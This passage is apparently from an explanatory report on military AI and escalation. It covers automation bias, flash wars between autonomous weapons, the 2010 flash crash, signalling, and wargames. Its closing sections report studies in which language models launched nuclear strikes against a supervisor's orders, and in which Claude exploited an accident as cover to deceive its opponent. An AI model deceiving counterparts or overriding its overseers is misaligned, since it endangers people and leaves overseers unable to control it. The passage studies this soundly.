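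These figures show how quickly commanders received recommendations, but not how long they considered each one or how many they refused. They also show that software has removed a practical limit on the scope of a war. A government that once ran out of prepared targets after a few days had to stop and consider what to do next, but when software refills the list overnight, the government pauses only if its leaders decide to. The figures don't show that software caused either war to widen, since political leaders chose both campaigns.

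### Trust, training and time

Horowitz expects people to get better at working with these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first, people are overconfident and miss its errors. After some accidents, they trust it less than it deserves, even though it has improved. With enough experience, their trust becomes calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the technology works.

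Distrust can also be dangerous, because a commander who ignores good software may miss its correct finding that a warning was false. Horowitz gives an example of misplaced distrust from a survey in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. But he thinks a little too much distrust might be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias.

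The best evidence that training helps comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the nine-country survey. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to how often the civilians changed theirs.

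It is less clear that training made the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and people who get into West Point differ from other students in many ways. Both groups also failed to follow the AI's correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so the cadets were better only at rejecting its wrong advice. The test also did not include people who were tired, frightened or had already seen 99 good recommendations that day.

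Hawley is more pessimistic, after more than 35 years of working with Patriot. An American general asked him how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this and need long practice on difficult cases. After 2003 the army started teaching crews to question the system, but it didn't lengthen their training much and still moves them to other jobs before they become expert. In later tests, similar mistakes occurred when events departed from the script. Calibration is hardest for the events that matter most to escalation, because no crew gets much experience of a rival's first attack.

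Horowitz also expects faster detection to give leaders more time, reducing the pressure to act on a false warning. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people would have to spend extra time checking the software's answer. If the software detects a launch two minutes sooner but checking takes three minutes, the leader has one minute less to decide. If a separate sensor can confirm the launch in 20 seconds, the leader gains 100 seconds. Horowitz's argument therefore works best where officers already have an independent way to check. Without one, they must either use up the time gained or trust the machine, which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to do in 1983.

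### Whether approval is an illusion

Hill and Gerras predict that overloaded officers will approve actions in bundles or accept whatever the machine recommends. If they do, human approval gives only an illusion of control. Bundling in practice moves officers from in the loop to on the loop, even if the army still describes them as in the loop. Hill and Gerras add that officers may change the software's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more cases on its own or show them less information about each one. Their superiors would still see a person approving every decision, and might not discover the change until something went wrong.

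The F-18 case and Skitka's experiments support part of this argument, because people had the authority to stop a mistake and did not use it. But Hill and Gerras assume that officers cannot slow the flow of decisions, which is true when missiles are arriving but not when an army is working through its own list of targets. In that case, a commander can order fewer strikes or assign more reviewers. The argument is therefore much stronger for air defence than for the attacks most likely to widen a war.

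Annett and Giordano agree that final approval comes too late, but they want to move the human choice earlier rather than abandon it. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that by the time a strike reaches a human for approval, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little to decide. Requiring approval at every step would be too slow, so they propose building the commander's intent and policy limits into the software as constraints and weights that apply to everything it does. Long-term aims would stay fixed while the software adapted to local conditions within them.

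In the example of the communications truck, State A's government could tell the software to avoid cutting the enemy general off from his capital. Suppose the truck scores 90 for military value and the next target scores 60. If the government subtracts 50 points for cutting the link, the truck drops to 40 and is no longer the top recommendation. If it subtracts only 20, the truck still ranks first with 70, and the officer sees almost the same screen as before.

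This would put the political judgement in the hands of people with hours to think and diplomats to consult, which is better than asking an officer with four minutes. But Annett and Giordano offer a design without test results, and the weights could create an illusion of their own. Few ministers could say whether a chance of a ceasefire is worth 20 points or 50, or foresee how either number would affect thousands of recommendations. A flat ban on striking the link would be cruder, but a minister could understand it, and an officer could tell when a recommendation broke it.

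## When opposing automated systems react to each other

A government can set limits on its own weapons but not on its opponent's. When both sides use automated weapons, the amount of fire that follows an incident depends on how two sets of software interact, and nobody has run them together. The result could be a flash war, in which automated systems react to each other and start or escalate fighting before people can intervene.

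### From a false sign to an exchange of fire

Altmann and Sauer begin with a severe political crisis in which two countries' drone swarms operate close together. A swarm that waits for proof of an attack may be destroyed before the proof arrives. Its designers therefore have a reason to make it react to early signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, either by evading or by firing while it still can.

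Then something looks like an attack, perhaps a glint of sunlight that the software mistakes for a rocket's flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a malfunction. The first swarm fires, and the second, which really is under attack, fires back. The first swarm now has real missiles coming towards it and fires again, so the fighting escalates even though only the first shot was a mistake.

In Iraq in 2003, a day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, a US Army Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, according to Scharre's 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The exchange ended there, but it might have continued if other batteries had been set to fire automatically at any aircraft that attacked a radar.

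False signs can be rare and still be likely during a long crisis. Suppose one occurs, on average, for every 10,000 hours that two swarms face each other. If 20 pairs patrol day and night for 30 days, they face each other for a total of 14,400 hours, and the chance of at least one false sign is about 76 per cent.

Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to make surprise attacks more tempting, because swarms are cheap, put no pilots at risk and can attack from many directions at once. Such an attack would not be a flash war, because a leader would have chosen to escalate. But commanders who fear a surprise attack are likely to set their own weapons to react sooner, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

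The argument applies only when both sides have such weapons. A swarm that attacks an army without them may do great harm, but it will not set off an automatic reply.

### Why nobody can rehearse the encounter

A military can test its drone swarm against an identical one. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California did this with two teams of ten drones, using real flights and simulated shots. Both teams had the same aircraft and the same simple algorithm, which made each drone manoeuvre for a shot at an opponent. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes three rounds. The red team was leading the first 4–2 when the fight became a stalemate, the second ended 3–3, and red won the third 7–4. The result was different each time, even though the researchers had written the software for both sides.

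A real opponent would keep its software secret, since an enemy who can predict a weapon's reactions can exploit them, for example by provoking it into wasting its shots. Intelligence officers could help build a mock opponent for tests, but the real one might update its software the night before a battle. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan and Badman, 2025) lists "poor reliability in unfamiliar environments" among the risks of AI weapons. That risk applies when a weapon faces an enemy swarm that nobody has fought before.

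Two simple rules that each work well alone can run out of control together. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. Once a day, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second's. A few hours later, the second seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.27, so both prices rose by roughly 27 per cent a day, until the book cost $23,698,655.93.

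Neither seller would have found the problem by testing its software against a competitor with a fixed price. Nobody had bought the book by the time someone noticed and the price fell to $134.97. Starting from that price, the two rules would have taken about seven weeks to reach the peak, so people had plenty of time to intervene, but two swarms could go through as many rounds in a couple of minutes.

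### How fast fire could grow

The same arithmetic gives a simple model of a clash. In this invented example, side A fires an average of 1.5 shots for each shot it receives, and side B fires an average of 0.8. Each round of fire and return fire therefore multiplies A's fire by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If a round takes two seconds, there are 30 in a minute.

| Change in fire per round trip | Time per round trip | Fire after one minute, compared with the start |
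|---|---|---|
| × 1.2 | 2 seconds | About 237 times as much |
| × 0.9 | 2 seconds | About 4 per cent as much |
| × 1.2, with a person approving each round trip | 1 minute | 1.2 times as much |

The clash grows even though side B fires fewer shots than it receives. If B reduced its replies from 0.8 to 0.6 shots for each shot it receives, the multiplier would fall to 0.9 and the clash would end after about ten shots from A and six from B. But B does not know how many shots A fires in reply to each of B's, so it cannot tell whether its restraint is sufficient.

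Human approval slows escalation but doesn't change how much each reply exceeds the last. If an officer approves every reply, the violence will reach the same level but take 30 times as long. The delay helps if somebody uses it to refuse a reply or call the other side.

No force could keep this up for long. If A starts with one shot per round trip and has 96 in stock, it will run out in the 17th round trip, after about 34 seconds. A stock of 960 would last only until the 29th, after 58 seconds. Hits also destroy weapons that could have fired back, which lowers the multiplier. A runaway exchange is therefore likely to be a short burst of fire that ends when one or both sides have little left to shoot.

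### How far the weapons have to travel

Most weapons also take much longer than two seconds to reach their targets. Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, raised this objection with Scharre. He said a hypersonic weapon might take 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. Even ten minutes would be long enough for people to talk to each other.

Tousley is right about how quickly the damage can spread, but two forces can launch their weapons much faster than those weapons can arrive. Suppose two groups of ships, A and B, are 50 km apart, with radar aircraft overhead that can see launches immediately. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 167 seconds to travel between them. If the software on both sides replies to launches, and each round trip takes two seconds as before, A will fire its last missile more than two minutes before its first one lands.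 A's officers will have time to see what is happening, but they can stop only missiles that accept an abort order.

If the software may respond only to hits, each round trip takes more than five and a half minutes and A's stock lasts over an hour and a half, so commanders would have many chances to end the clash. The rule about what counts as an attack can therefore matter more than missile speed.

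This objection is weakest when the forces are very close together. Two groups of armed drones 900 metres apart could exchange fire about as quickly as in the model, because a bullet travelling at 900 metres per second would cross that distance in one second.

### From a clash to a wider war

Half a minute of fire between drones might not become a war. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of new technology and was interviewed by Scharre, worries more about networks of weapons than about a single one. She imagines autonomous patrols on both sides of the India-Pakistan border that are linked to other systems and allowed to escalate in self-defence. A clash in one valley might then loosen the firing rules for weapons hundreds of kilometres away, which have their own ammunition.

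Identical software adds to this danger. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake, as CNAS points out, but a fleet of identical weapons might. If a low sun causes a false alarm on one patrol, it could cause others along the same border that evening.

A clash can also spread if a weapon hits people. A missile that misses a drone might strike a crewed ship or land in a village. A government may feel it has to respond to the deaths of 40 sailors, even if it could have ignored the loss of 40 drones.

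Running out of ammunition ends the clash but may frighten the leaders. Each side now has a gap in its defences and may fear that the other will exploit it. If either has reserves nearby, it has a reason to send them forward quickly, and its opponent may take this for the start of an invasion.

Leaders often choose not to escalate after a drone is shot down. Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey have all shot down drones that entered their airspace, without starting a larger war. Scharre suggests this was partly because nobody disputed whose airspace it was. The risk is greater where two states claim the same territory. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim, and Japan sent a fighter to intercept it. Japan then announced it would shoot down drones entering its territory, and China said it would treat this as an act of war and "strike back". These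 were political statements, so both governments could still decide what to do when the next drone came. If they had programmed the same policies into their weapons, the next drone could have triggered both the shot and the retaliation.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example of automated systems reacting badly to each other comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) released their joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Two weeks later, SEC adviser Berman (2010) explained how the regulators had reached those findings in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*.

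The crash began with the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Morning | Buyers have orders in place for about 100,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:32 pm | An investment firm's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 pm | Buyers' orders are down to 15,000 contracts |
| Next four minutes or so | Buyers' orders fall to about 1,000 contracts, and the price drops by more than 5 per cent |
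| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange automatically stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| After the pause | The E-mini recovers, while hundreds of individual shares and funds collapse and then rebound |

The firm had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even as the number of real buyers fell. A sale of this size normally took hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

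Trading firms' own automatic limits stopped their software when prices moved too far. People at the firms also did not know whether the prices they saw were real, and many stopped trading until they could find out, which left even fewer buyers. Some shares traded for a penny during the recovery. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell by 36 per cent, then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

Investigators and researchers still disagree about the causes. Berman said that high-frequency traders had not directly caused the wave of selling, although they sold as prices fell. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the market, and he later pleaded guilty. He had used software to place large orders and cancel them before anyone could accept. A CFTC official called him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buyers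 and sellers. But Scharre writes that Sarao's program was reportedly off during the steepest part of the fall, and he thinks several causes combined.

Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically stop trading when prices move too far. The first new one paused trading in a share whose price had moved 10 per cent in five minutes. Circuit breakers limit the damage from a crash but do not prevent the initial fall. On one day in August 2015, they stopped trading more than 1,200 times.

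### What carries over to war

The crash shows that automated systems can make each other's behaviour worse even if most of them are working as designed. The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume came from other programs trading the same contracts among themselves. A weapon could make a similar error if it treated enemy responses to its own fire as evidence of a planned attack.

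Officers watching two swarms fight may be able to stop their own side but be too confused to know whether they should. Traders had several minutes during the crash, but many used them to work out whether their data were correct. CNAS describes the same problem in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several automatic safety systems started within 13 seconds but the operators took eight minutes to discover that a vital valve was closed.

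It would also be hard to establish afterwards who started the fight. Even with the exchanges' help, the SEC needed three months to collect and analyse the data on share trading, and experts told its staff that events could not be reconstructed to the millisecond. Two hostile governments might have only hours to decide who fired first, each with its own records and little reason to trust the other's.

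The main difference from markets is that no authority has control over both sides in a war. One exchange handled all the trading in the E-mini, so it could stop every buyer and seller at once without asking them. After the crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can switch off two countries' weapons together or undo the sinking of a ship. States would have to create their own equivalents of circuit breakers, separately or by agreement.

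In one respect, though, a clash between automated weapons is easier to stop than a market crash. Traders who withdrew made the fall worse, because a market needs buyers. When a military stops firing, the multiplier in the model drops to zero, and the clash ends if the other side is only replying. If the other side is not only replying, the side that stopped could lose its whole force.

Adversaries in war also want to hurt each other, and may deliberately provoke an automated reply. Sarao's false orders show that people will manipulate automated systems for money, and a third country or an armed group could have a stronger motive to start a fight between two of its enemies. The market evidence therefore makes a runaway clash plausible, but it can't show how often one would happen.

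### Automated exchanges in cyberspace

Tousley made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where a bad event can unfold in milliseconds. Militaries also have strong reasons to automate their cyber defences. In 2015 General Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told senators that the Pentagon had 15,000 networks and that repairing their flaws by hand took months. "The humans should be out of the loop," he said. A year later, DARPA held a contest in which programs found software flaws and repaired or exploited them without human help.

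Escalation becomes a risk when an automated defence is also allowed to strike back at the source of an attack. Suppose State A's software detects an intrusion and disables the foreign server it came from. The server belongs to State B's army, which also uses it to pass messages between its air-defence headquarters and its radars. B's software responds by disabling several of A's servers. Within seconds, both militaries have lost some of their communications, and officers on each side know that an enemy might disable communications just before an air raid. Either side could mistake the cyber exchange for preparation for a raid, and that mistake could start a clash between physical weapons.

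The evidence that cyber weapons spread too far is stronger than the evidence that they set off automatic counter-attacks. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, infected computers in 150 countries, according to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). It did little harm outside Iran because its makers designed it to attack only a particular type of industrial equipment, let each copy spread by USB drive to only three other machines, and set a date for it to erase itself. The Russian program NotPetya had no such safeguards. In 2017 it spread beyond its intended targets in Ukraine and caused $10 billion in damage around the world, though neither it nor Stuxnet started a war.

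The stock of unknown software flaws also limits cyber exchanges. An attacking program costs almost nothing to copy, but it needs a flaw to enter through, and defenders can repair that flaw once they find it. Stuxnet used four flaws that the software's makers did not know about. An exchange could end when both sides run out of unknown flaws, unless their software can find new ones quickly enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI could make cyber conflict cheaper and more widespread if attack improves faster than defence.

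### How likely is a flash war?

There is no known case of a flash war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticizes claims about AI and escalation for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames that illustrate the danger without testing it. The criticism is fair. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, for example, constructs five scenarios of how such weapons might affect a crisis, and Altmann and Sauer take their real examples of runaway software from Amazon and the stock market.

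But the conditions for a flash war have hardly existed yet. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a paper first posted in 2025, notes that people remotely fly most of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The autonomous drones that reached Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were searching for propane tanks, which cannot return fire. Ships' automatic guns fire at incoming missiles, not at the crews who launched them. The absence of a flash war so far is therefore weak evidence about what would happen between two large autonomous forces.

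Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might be several decades before large-scale fighting moves too fast for people to keep up. Smaller encounters at that speed could happen much sooner. Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners in March 2026 so they could train AI for more autonomous drones, and Russia is testing such drones of its own.

Another objection is that leaders can refuse to widen a clash. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. It told one group how far a rival nuclear power had adopted AI and left the other uncertain. In the opening round, the two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and the players looked for ways to slow the crisis down. These results are encouraging evidence about leaders, although games with so few players could easily miss a moderate effect. They also provide little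 evidence about a flash war, because the players were choosing a government's responses, not watching two sets of software exchange fire.

CSIS adds that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, since wars are rare, and that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm. Both points may be true of software that advises a president. But a swarm only needs to detect what looks like a missile before it fires, and a local commander's permission to fire in self-defence is enough to start the exchange, even if people keep every other decision. That permission may look reasonable until the other side's commander gives the same one.

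The objections make a long war fought entirely by machines look improbable. They make a much weaker case against a short clash between nearby forces that are allowed to answer fire with more fire. A president could still refuse to escalate after such a clash, but by then sailors might be dead, much of a fleet's ammunition might be gone, and there might be no reliable account of who fired first.

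## Signalling and escalation choices in wargames

To keep a clash from growing, a government has to show its opponent where it intends to stop and judge whether the opponent intends to stop too. It shows this by signalling, which means saying or doing something to change what the opponent believes about the government's intentions. A leader can warn that an attack on a certain city will bring retaliation, leave an obvious target alone, stop bombing for a few days, or offer terms.

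*Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, sets three aims for wartime decisions: discouraging further escalation, giving the enemy reasons to de-escalate, and ending the war on terms that last. It argues that no single plan serves all three, so a government has to adapt as the enemy's choices reveal its resolve and misperceptions, which assumes that people made those choices rather than automated weapons.

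People misread each other's signals even when no machine is involved. In December 1965 the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam for 37 days to show it was willing to negotiate, and the government in Hanoi dismissed the pause as a trick. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy's advisers thought the Soviet leadership had ordered the attack, and some wanted to bomb the site that had fired the missile. Kennedy waited, and the crisis eased the next day.

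### Signals from a machine

When an autonomous weapon attacks, the other side also has to consider that the weapon may have made a mistake. Suppose State B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that State A has decided to widen their war, in which case A would certainly attack a particular airbase the next day. If A has not decided to do so, crewed aircraft would hit the base by mistake on one day in 1,000, and autonomous drones on one day in 50. If A's aircraft hit the base the next day, B can be about 99 per cent sure that the attack was deliberate if they were crewed, but only about 85 per cent sure if they were autonomous drones.

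This doubt helps A's government when the attack really was a malfunction, because B has more reason to believe its explanation. But a government that attacked on purpose can use the same excuse. Deliberate warnings also become less convincing, since B may blame bad software if A hits an empty runway to show what it could do. Restraint is just as hard to interpret, because a drone that flies past an enemy ship may have orders to spare it or may have failed to recognise it.

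A pause in attacks works as a signal only if the other side can tell that it is deliberate. Suppose side A's drones attack side B at irregular times, once every two hours on average. By chance, a gap of three hours or more will follow about 22 per cent of attacks, and a gap of 12 hours or more will follow about one in 400. A would therefore have to hold its fire for about 12 hours before B could tell from the fighting alone that the pause was deliberate, and B could use that time to repair its defences. A could announce the pause instead, but B would have to believe the announcement.

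The signal may also go to a machine. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signs that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Some experienced players in the 2023 CSIS crisis games wanted to send more surveillance aircraft to the region for early warning, but feared that a rival's automated warning system might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Players who did not know how much AI the rival used made more effort to reach its leaders through diplomats.

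### Getting a truce to every weapon

Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that nobody has a good answer for how a government would end a war fought at superhuman speed. He compared the commanders in such a war to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but can't intervene in each action.

After both governments agree to stop, the order still has to reach every weapon. Suppose A has 200 drones in the air when it agrees to a truce, and each has a 99 per cent chance of receiving the order. On average two will miss it, and there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one will keep looking for targets. If that drone finds one, B sees an attack during a truce.

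In January 1815, British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Both governments could easily understand why the battle had happened. A drone strike two hours after a truce would be harder to explain, because people expect orders to travel in seconds.

Time limits on missions would help here too. If A's longest mission lasts eight hours and A launches nothing after noon, a truce that starts at 20:00 doesn't depend on reaching any drone by radio. But the fighting would go on for eight more hours, and B would have to believe that the drones stop after eight hours. A could also tell B which drones it has lost contact with and where they were heading. That might save the truce, but it would also help B shoot them down, so A would probably do it only if it was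 confident that the war was ending.

### Giving up control as a threat

A state can also give up some control on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose books of the 1960s shaped Cold War thinking about threats, argued that a state can gain by limiting its own freedom to back down. Few opponents will believe a threat to start a war that would ruin both sides, but they may believe a threat to do something that could start such a war by accident. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

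Suppose A sets its border patrols to fire automatically, which creates a 2 per cent chance each day of a clash that neither side can stop. A has not threatened to start a war on any particular day, but if B holds out for 30 days, the chance of war is about 45 per cent, so B has a reason to settle early. If B also sets its patrols to fire automatically, adding an equal risk, the chance over 30 days rises to about 70 per cent. Both sides then have a reason to settle, but neither wants to settle first.

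The threat fails if B thinks it is a bluff, as would the automatic blockade of Cuba that Horowitz imagined. B also needs some way to give in. The leader who makes the threat chooses how much risk to run, but no longer decides whether or when the war begins. Automation may make such threats more convincing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed to gain credibility because they reduced human control.

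### Wargames with autonomous weapons and drones

In a wargame that RAND ran for its 2020 study, players put their systems on different autonomous settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of those systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

A player who switches a weapon to a more autonomous setting shows determination and also removes the delay in which a person might have noticed that something was wrong. People contributed to the escalation by choosing the settings, but they did not choose the particular step that the machines took.

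RAND also found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. An opponent considering an attack on a crewed ship in a disputed strait knows that it will kill sailors and that their government will find it hard to do nothing. But replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

One game can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. With other players or another crisis, the same weapons might not have caused escalation. RAND called its report exploratory and recommended games with more scenarios.

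The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames on drones had more reassuring results. Players who lost an uncrewed aircraft responded more mildly than players who lost a crewed one. This fits President Trump's decision in 2019 to cancel a strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone, since no one had been killed or captured.

The two sets of results are compatible because Lin-Greenberg's players had time to decide how to respond to a loss, whereas RAND's inadvertent escalation came from weapons that acted before people could. Mild responses also carry a risk. A government that expects a mild response may shoot down drones more readily, and a government with no pilots at stake may send its drones further into disputed airspace. There would then be more incidents, though each would be less dangerous.

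### Early tests of language models

Since 2024, researchers have also run crisis games in which language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, make the decisions. Militaries are interested in using these models as planners and advisers. For example, the American Thunderforge programme is meant to use them to draft operations plans and wargame possible courses of action, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025).

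Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first such experiments in 2024. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each run, a single model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyber-attack. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested each of five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, ten times from each starting situation.

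All five models escalated at first, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the worst. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. They also report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including some that launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

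None of this shows how people would have played, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, in which small Chinese militia boats surrounded an aircraft carrier group. In the first move, they recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. Whatever they recommended, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews. In the second move, the teams had to respond to China's reaction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each set-up.

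GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more advanced models were less like the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon to pick targets.

Telling the experts that the weapon was more or less accurate, or that its crew had more or less training, made no significant difference to what they recommended. Their responses after the accident did differ depending on whether China seemed to want to escalate or to keep things as they were.

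The models were poor at imitating particular people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result, and when a model wrote out a team's discussion, the players agreed so much that Lamparth and colleagues call it farcical. This is a serious weakness if a government wants a model to predict how a particular foreign leader will interpret a signal.

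### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's 2026 experiment at King's College London used newer models and let them deceive each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, from a list of 30 options. These ran from complete surrender (−95) through all-out conventional war (100) to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the options but not these numbers.

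| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or more ("tactical use") | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more ("strategic threat") | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini's moves roughly matched its announcements only half of the time. Claude's did in 84 per cent of low-level moves, but 70 per cent of its middle-level moves were more aggressive than it had announced. Threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose, in about 7 per cent of moves, was to return all its forces to where they had started.

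Payne also built in accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of the games. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made it knew that this was unintended. Some models used the confusion instead of telling their opponent the truth. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars resulted from such accidents. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the simulation raised both to 1,000.

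In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, set as a fixed last turn, it crossed the line every time and won three-quarters of the games. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### What the rules reward

The headline result was that 95 per cent of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same figure for signalling and threats. Payne's paper reports 95 per cent for both tactical nuclear use and nuclear signalling by both sides. But it counts every option from 450 upwards as use, and the options at 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities. Some of the games in the first row of the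 table may therefore have involved a threat but no explosion.

A bigger problem is that the rules favoured the side that escalated. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that kept matching its opponent gained nothing, and one that made a concession usually lost ground. The two sides destroyed each other only if both chose strategic nuclear war in the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win. The game also left out the task of governing the country afterwards and any objections from voters, allies or generals.

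The stories also pushed the models toward escalation. In one, the model learned that its enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In others, it would lose its allies or its place as a great power if it backed down. After briefings like these, it is hardly surprising that no model made a concession. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* makes the related criticism that abstract games between models offer only limited insight into real escalation.

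GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

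Payne's games lasted longer, which explains part of the difference. Each had about 31 decisions, and if every decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. That is still only half of Payne's figure. The rest probably comes from the design of the games, in which models had to respond to an opponent's last move under rules that penalised restraint, rather than answer a single question.

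Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of rules in a game with no story. In every round, two models each chose whether to attack or do nothing. The pay-offs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round attacking was always the better choice. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
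|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, but players can send messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Players could promise peace and attack anyway, but the messages still prevented about a third of the wars. This modestly supports the value of signalling, though only between models in a very simple game. Knowing when the game would end led to more wars. A player has no reason to hold back in the tenth and last round, so each player expects an attack then and has less reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Real governments seldom know when their rivalry will end, but an ultimatum or a closing window for attack can have a similar effect.

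### Where the escalation comes from

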